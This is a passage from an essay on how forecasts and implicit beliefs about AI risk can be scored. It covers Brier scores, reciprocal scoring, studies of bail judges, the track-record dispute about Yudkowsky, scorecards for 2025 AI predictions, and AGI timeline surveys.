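When an act is meant to change the outcome, such as a pause to prevent a catastrophe, the analyst would have to estimate whether the catastrophe would have happened without the pause, and people on opposite sides would probably disagree about that. The score is much more reliable for acts that protect a person without changing the outcome, such as buying insurance or hedging an investment. Scoring only these protective acts would exclude much of what people do about AI risk, including working on safety and campaigning for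 regulation.

### Events that leave nobody to keep score

If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. People will therefore only ever read scores from worlds where humanity survived, and there a forecast that gave extinction a probability of *q* has a Brier score of *q*². That score is lowest, and so best, at *q* = 0, whatever the forecaster believes. Suppose the chance of extinction this decade really is 50%. If humanity survives, an honest forecaster who said 50% will score 0.25, and one who said 0% will get a perfect score of 0.

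The threshold score has the same flaw, since anyone who took a precaution against extinction loses *c* and anyone who declined loses nothing. All forecasters who care about their scores would therefore have a reason to forecast a zero chance of extinction. Surviving a decade is still evidence against someone who gave survival only a 10% chance.

Even without this problem, the feedback would come too late to help. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the subject as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

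#### Milestones

One possible proxy is an earlier event that would be more likely if a catastrophe were coming, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control for a week. Suppose two forecasters agree that this event has an 80% chance of happening if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance otherwise. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%, so should give the event a 44% chance. The second puts it at 2%, so should give the event about a 21% chance. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is about 2.1 in favour of the first forecaster. If it does not, the ratio is about 1.4 in favour of the second.

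This works only if both forecasters accept the 80% and 20% in advance. Otherwise, a milestone can show who predicted it better but barely change the larger disagreement, as happened with Barnett's bet.

#### Forecasting other forecasters

Another proxy is other people's judgment. In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn a better score the closer their answers are to the median of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If they expect that group to work hard and reason well, their best strategy is to work hard on the question themselves.

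Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group could win $100 for coming closest to the true values, and another for coming closest to the answers of *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. A control group was entered in a random draw regardless of accuracy.

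The people who had to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those scored against the truth, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. Matching the superforecasters worked slightly less well on a second measure, which used the whole range of values people considered plausible. The review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this setup differs from reciprocal scoring proper, because participants predicted the forecasts of an expert panel rather than those of their peers.

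Karger and colleagues acknowledge several ways the method could fail. Forecasters might copy a bias they expect others to share, ignore information only they have, settle on an easy answer, or collude with a friend in the other group. Shared bias is a particularly serious risk for questions about extinction. Someone who privately gives extinction a 40% chance but expects the other group's median to be 3% does best by answering 3%, so the method would hide the disagreement the observer wanted to measure.

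The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants to give their own forecasts and predict each other's. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), those who predicted others best expected less danger. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the worst fifth. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

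The paper suggests that people with lower estimates may have understood their opponents' arguments better. That is possible, but people often assume that others think as they do. If most participants gave low probabilities, those who did could have predicted the other participants' answers well without understanding anyone's arguments.

A panel's forecast can also provide a provisional score for an act. Suppose a panel puts the chance of extinction at 3%, and a person can take a precaution with a threshold of 1%. If the panel is right, the expected loss is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097 from taking the precaution and 0.03 × 0.99 = 0.0297 from declining it. The difference, 0.02, is the panel's probability minus the threshold. A person who declined would get a worse provisional score, but only because they disagreed with the panel, which might be wrong.

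## Records of implicit beliefs that have been graded

The most rigorous comparison of implicit beliefs with outcomes comes from bail hearings. A judge presumably grants release before trial to defendants whose risk of missing court or committing a new crime seems below some threshold, and jails the rest. Outsiders don't know the threshold, but a judge who sticks to one implicitly ranks everyone jailed as riskier than everyone released. Researchers can check that ranking because busy judges make thousands of these decisions.

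### Bail judges and an algorithm

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used machine learning to predict what defendants would do if released, and compared the predictions with the decisions of judges in New York City. In one simulation, jailing the defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number jailed, or alternatively could have cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

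These figures depend on how Kleinberg and colleagues handled missing outcomes. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. The judge may have jailed that person because of something that happened at the hearing, so released defendants with the same criminal record are not a reliable guide to what the jailed defendant would have done.

New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so analysts can compare judges who see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. An analyst can take the 90 released by the lenient judge and have the algorithm jail the ten it ranks as riskiest. That leaves two groups of 80 released defendants, all with known outcomes. If eight of the algorithm's 80 commit crimes and ten of the stricter judge's 80 do, the algorithm chose better. Analysts can't make this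 comparison for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), Kleinberg and colleagues simulated results for those defendants under several assumptions about what the judges had noticed.

A judge who does worse than the algorithm may still have accurate beliefs. For example, the judge may be more reluctant to jail a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old who is equally likely to abscond. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some other goals judges might have, such as preventing violent crime, but they compared the algorithm with the pooled decisions of all the judges. To conclude from that comparison that judges misjudge risk, an analyst has to assume that the judges all have the same goals, apply them equally to every defendant, and have equally good private information.

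### Mistaken beliefs or different goals

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used weaker assumptions to work out when decisions can reveal mistaken beliefs. He first showed that any pattern of decisions is compatible with accurate beliefs if every fact about a defendant might affect what the judge wants, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way had they been released.

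Two restrictions make a test possible. The analyst assumes that some facts, such as previous missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The analyst also uses the decisions of more lenient judges to put bounds on how often jailed defendants would have missed court if released.

If only race and age affect a judge's goals, a judge with accurate beliefs applies the same threshold *c* to all defendants of the same race and age. The judge releases those whose risk of missing court is at most *c* and jails those whose risk is at least *c*. The average risk is then at most *c* in any released group and at least *c* in any jailed group, whatever the judge noticed in court. If a released group misses court more often than a jailed group would have, no threshold combined with accurate beliefs can explain the decisions. Rambachan calls this a misranking.

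For example, suppose lenient judges release 95 of 100 low-risk defendants, and eight of the 95 miss court. Even if all five jailed defendants would have missed court too, the total could not exceed 13. A stricter judge releases 70 from a similar group of 100, and seven of them miss court. At most six of the 30 people this judge jailed, or 20%, would then have missed court. If the same judge also releases people from a high-risk group, and 35% of them miss court, the judge's threshold would have to be both at least 35% and at most 20%, which is impossible.

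The October 2022 version of the paper describes data on arrests in New York between November 2008 and November 2013, with 569,256 cases and 265 judges in the main sample. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who had each heard at least 5,000. He used the outcomes of people whom other judges had released to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, then looked for misrankings between the riskier and safer halves.

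| Facts that may affect the judge's goals | Judges who failed the test | Judges who failed after a correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is necessary because 25 tests at the usual 5% level could produce one or two false positives even if every judge had accurate beliefs. Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes corresponds to five of the 25 busiest. The estimate is a lower bound because a judge can pass the test and still be wrong about risk in ways the test can't detect.

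The judges who failed acted as if high-risk and low-risk defendants were more alike than they were. If two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%, for instance, such a judge might act as if the risks were 67% and 33%. Rambachan's method can measure how far apart the judge's beliefs about the two groups are, but not their level. A judge who acted as if the risks were 75% and 43% would get the same result, because in both cases the odds for the high-risk group are about four times the odds for the low-risk group. The true odds differ by a factor of 16.

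The largest misrankings all involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Rambachan calculated that if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed, but only for those defendants, the results would be at least as good as the judges' own, however society weighed unnecessary jailing against missed court dates. Replacing those judges in every case could make the worst-case result up to 25% worse under some weightings, perhaps because the judges had useful private information about less extreme cases.

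A judge who jails people to punish them for previously missing court dates could also fail the test without misjudging risk. Faulty records can also make judges appear mistaken. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined judges' justifications in cases from Harris County, Texas, that looked similar in the data but ended differently. It found errors on forms, out-of-county crimes missing from the database, and facts that had come up only at the hearing.

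Extra information does not always improve decisions, however. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* describes judges who could overrule an algorithm and knew things it did not use, such as whether a defendant had mental health problems. They overruled 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones. Of these judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm.

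### The 2022 dispute over track records

People who comment on AI make far fewer comparable judgments than a bail judge, and they choose which ones to make. Much of what they say also has no probability or deadline. In May 2022, users of the forum LessWrong argued over whether such statements can count as a track record.

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticised Yudkowsky for mocking the forecasters on Metaculus while publishing no comparable forecasts of his own. Yudkowsky had written that he avoided naming years because he feared that probabilities he put into words would be "stupider than my intuitions". But he acknowledged that his "outward behavior" seemed to reveal a median date for AGI well before 2050. He was inferring his own belief from his conduct, as an outside observer would. A median well before 2050 is compatible with almost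 any probability of AGI by 2030, so it is not enough to score him on earlier dates.

Jotto999 set four requirements for a forecasting record. The forecaster must register the forecasts in advance, make them clear enough that people will agree on what happened, attach probabilities to them, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Otherwise the forecaster is like a financial pundit who always warns that a recession may be coming and takes credit whenever the market falls.

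Jotto999 and Kokotajlo first disagreed about what Yudkowsky had said, before anyone could ask whether he had been right. The post originally stated that Yudkowsky had "claimed" to have a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that the quotations showed no such claim, and Jotto999 changed the word to "implied".

Yudkowsky replied with an example of what he considered a successful prediction. In April 2022, after the Metaculus forecast date for an early form of AGI had moved about five years closer, he had asked what the site would predict its own forecast to be in three years. He said the question implied that the date would move closer again, and a month later it did.

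But dates on Metaculus move a lot in both directions. One forecaster responded by giving an 80% chance that the date on a related question would move five years closer at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move five years further away. Both happened, as the median went from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later returned to 2038. If a move towards the present had a 95% chance under Yudkowsky's view and an 80% chance under the ordinary view, then seeing one favours his view by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

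#### Who won the 2008 debate?

Yudkowsky also said that he had done better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about whether AI could suddenly improve itself and take over the world. Commenters went through the debate to check his claim.

Zack Davis found one fairly clear result, which was that Hanson had been wrong about CYC, a hand-built database of facts. Hanson had predicted that AI would be able to use CYC well before it could use ordinary human writing, and the success of language models showed otherwise. But Davis thought that judging in retrospect whose worldview was "less surprised" by events was too subjective to count as a track record. Kokotajlo gave Yudkowsky more credit for saying that AGI was important and might come fairly soon when many others expected it much later or not at all.

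Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky had done better than Hanson on some questions, including the general potential of AI. But he thought events had counted against Yudkowsky's view on the central question, whether a small group could quickly take over the world with AI, because AI development had become a billion-dollar business. Another commenter, habryka, replied that OpenAI had perhaps 30 employees when it released the language model GPT-2 and 60 when it released GPT-3, so small teams could still lead the field. Christiano answered that neither model had come close to taking over the world.

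They largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about which side the facts supported, so a likelihood ratio for the original claim mostly reflects the views of whoever chose it. Ten months later, Davis counted about 290 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4, and habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. A figure that both sides accept can settle part of an old argument, even if nobody agreed in advance to use it.

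Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argued that Jotto999's standard would exclude most of the evidence about how well people reason. He guessed that a hundred forecasts about narrow AI benchmarks would provide only 1% to 10% of the evidence relevant to judging someone's views on AGI. He also accused Jotto999 of a double standard for sharing a critical review of Yudkowsky's record that relied on the same sort of informal statements. Jotto999 replied that when someone without a scored record claims to anticipate events well, it is reasonable to point out statements that look wrong.

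Jotto999 was right that nobody can calculate a Brier score from such statements. But anyone who counts Yudkowsky's wrong old remarks against him should also credit him for correct ones that were equally clear.

### Garfinkel's review

The review that Bensinger had in mind was by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom more weight than the views of other thoughtful people who had studied the subject for a long time. He listed six examples of what he saw as overconfidence, and considered two of them fairly clear:

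- In an essay last updated in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and by default he expected it to lead to human extinction.
- In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three other examples depend more on the reader's own views about AI. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined a small team with little computing power suddenly creating an AI that could transform the economy within weeks. Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had overrated his own early arguments for AI risk and, later, an argument based on the mathematics of rational choice. The sixth example was Yudkowsky's apparent failure to acknowledge his earlier mistakes.

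Even the clear examples can't be scored without assuming a probability. If Yudkowsky's guess about nanotechnology meant a 50% chance by 2010, its Brier score is 0.25, but if it meant 90%, the score is 0.81. Yudkowsky was also only about 20 when he finished the essay. Garfinkel acknowledges this but still considers the belief relevant because it so closely resembled Yudkowsky's later views on AI.

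Garfinkel says that he picked Yudkowsky's bad predictions and that a full survey would give a better impression of him. The sample can show that Yudkowsky has made serious mistakes, but not how often he makes them. Someone who got 80 of 100 predictions right would look like a bad forecaster if a reviewer listed only the six worst.

Some commenters objected to the examples, and others to the conclusion. One argued that if Yudkowsky is overconfident, readers should reduce his probabilities but still give his views substantial weight. Another said that Yudkowsky never admitted specific failed predictions. That commenter withdrew the claim after Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky saying that he had not foreseen AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and had lost money betting against its rate of improvement. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his general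 claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

### Recent scorecards

Predictions about a single year are easier to grade. *2025 in AI predictions* graded 12 claims about 2025 made between 2023 and 2025. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false, mostly false or probably false. Most of the mistaken claims overestimated AI, although the author's own prediction underestimated it.

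The author calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect fast progress, so we can't conclude that AI commentators are wrong five times out of six. Only one of the 12 claims came with a probability, a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Its Brier score is 0.36.

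The grader also had to decide what some of the claims meant. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as "false in the relevant sense" and rejects lines of code as a measure, but a grader who counted lines might have reached a different verdict.

A second, independent grader would show how much such choices matter, but high agreement alone would not be strong evidence that the grading is reliable. If two graders each marked ten of the 12 claims false at random, they would still agree on almost nine claims on average. The graders should therefore report how far their agreement exceeds chance.

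Several people have graded *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard published around its second anniversary covers eight of his predictions:

| Verdict in mid-2026 | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026; effective computing power keeps growing about tenfold a year; investment accelerates towards $1 trillion |
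| Wrong | Open-source AI fades, leaving the United States with a lasting lead |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a formal US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029; superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s |

The grader chose the predictions and ran a website devoted to the scorecard. Claude, Anthropic's language model, gathered much of the evidence, which the grader then reviewed. The table leaves out revenue, which at the time was well below the roughly $100 billion a year Aschenbrenner had sketched. Including it could have added a second miss.

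The one "wrong" verdict depends a lot on how the prediction is interpreted. Chinese open models were then perhaps three to six months behind the best closed ones, so they had not faded as predicted. A commenter called the prediction a miss but not a clear one, because the closed models were still well ahead and investors plainly expected them to stay there. The grader kept the verdict because of the essay's wording, but accepted that the margin was not huge. Under a condition set in advance in the scorecard, the verdict would return to "open" if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

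Agreement between scorecards can also be misleading. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's figure for the growth in effective computing power and found it roughly right. The later scorecard based its verdict on Delisle's audit, so the two amount to one piece of evidence.

#### Could a language model do the grading?

A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* suggested using a language model to collect every casual prediction by about 100 prominent AI commentators and grade them automatically. This would largely prevent graders from choosing which claims to grade, as long as someone fixed the list of people and the dates beforehand. It would work best for predictions of benchmark scores, which already contain a number.

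For vaguer remarks, the model would have to supply a deadline or probability that the speaker never gave. A fair test would give the same remarks to several models and several people, hide the outcomes from all of them, and measure how often they extracted the same event, date and probability. The model should also be able to classify a remark as containing no forecast, or the database would fill up with the model's guesses.

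### Explicit forecasts for 2025

A survey avoids most of these difficulties because researchers choose the questions first. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer.

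| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
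| Americans who consider technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The median forecasts were good for most benchmarks but poor for revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, though even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

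The forecasters also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models. Their median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The mean Brier score of those medians is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

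Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, so the share of ranges in the table may be based on the earlier figure. The benchmark's organisers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The second group scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (*p* = 0.39). So forecasting benchmarks accurately for a year was little evidence of having better AI timelines. Some people, like Barnett, expect AI to do well on benchmarks long before it transforms the economy.

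### Current timelines

Explicit forecasts of AGI now differ by decades. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel, surveyed in April and May, expected more than half of its members to agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

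The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. For superforecasters the figures were 80% and 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI won't arrive this century. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance of arrival by the median date gives the typical expert roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

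In November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published much shorter timelines in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless a deliberate slowdown prevented it. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Some of the gap comes from timing, because AI advanced a great deal between May and November. The events also differ. An AI that beats top experts but is used only inside the company that built it would meet the AI Futures Project's description but not the panel's, which requires a commercial product. The disagreement is still very large, since the panel's median figures imply only about a 20% chance of its version of AGI by 2039.

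The end of 2027 will provide some evidence about who is right. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening by then and another gives it 5%. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10 in favour of the first. If it doesn't, the ratio is only 1.9 in favour of the second, which would not refute the short timelines.

One of the panel's questions, which will have an answer within weeks, is about the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. The panel's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so all three medians will probably turn out too low.

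| Belief | Can anyone score it now? |
|---|---|
| New York judges' ranking of defendants by risk | Partly, because lenient judges' cases limit the missing outcomes |
| Survey forecasts for 2025 | Yes, except where the question lost its meaning |
| The 12 claims about 2025 | As right or wrong, but only one has a Brier score |
| The panel's forecast of AI task length for 2026 | At the end of December |
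| The AI Futures Project's forecast for the period before 2028 | At the start of 2028, or sooner if it happens |
| The panel's AGI forecast for this century | Only once most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, or in 2100 |
| Yudkowsky's implied median before 2050 | Not yet, and even then only as one point on his timeline |

None of these records pairs an implicit belief with the same person's stated forecast of the same event. The bail judges' decisions came without stated probabilities. The 421 forecasters did state probabilities, but they gave no record of how they saved, invested or chose their jobs. An easy first step would be to ask the forecasters in the next survey, before anyone knows the results, how they have acted on their beliefs.
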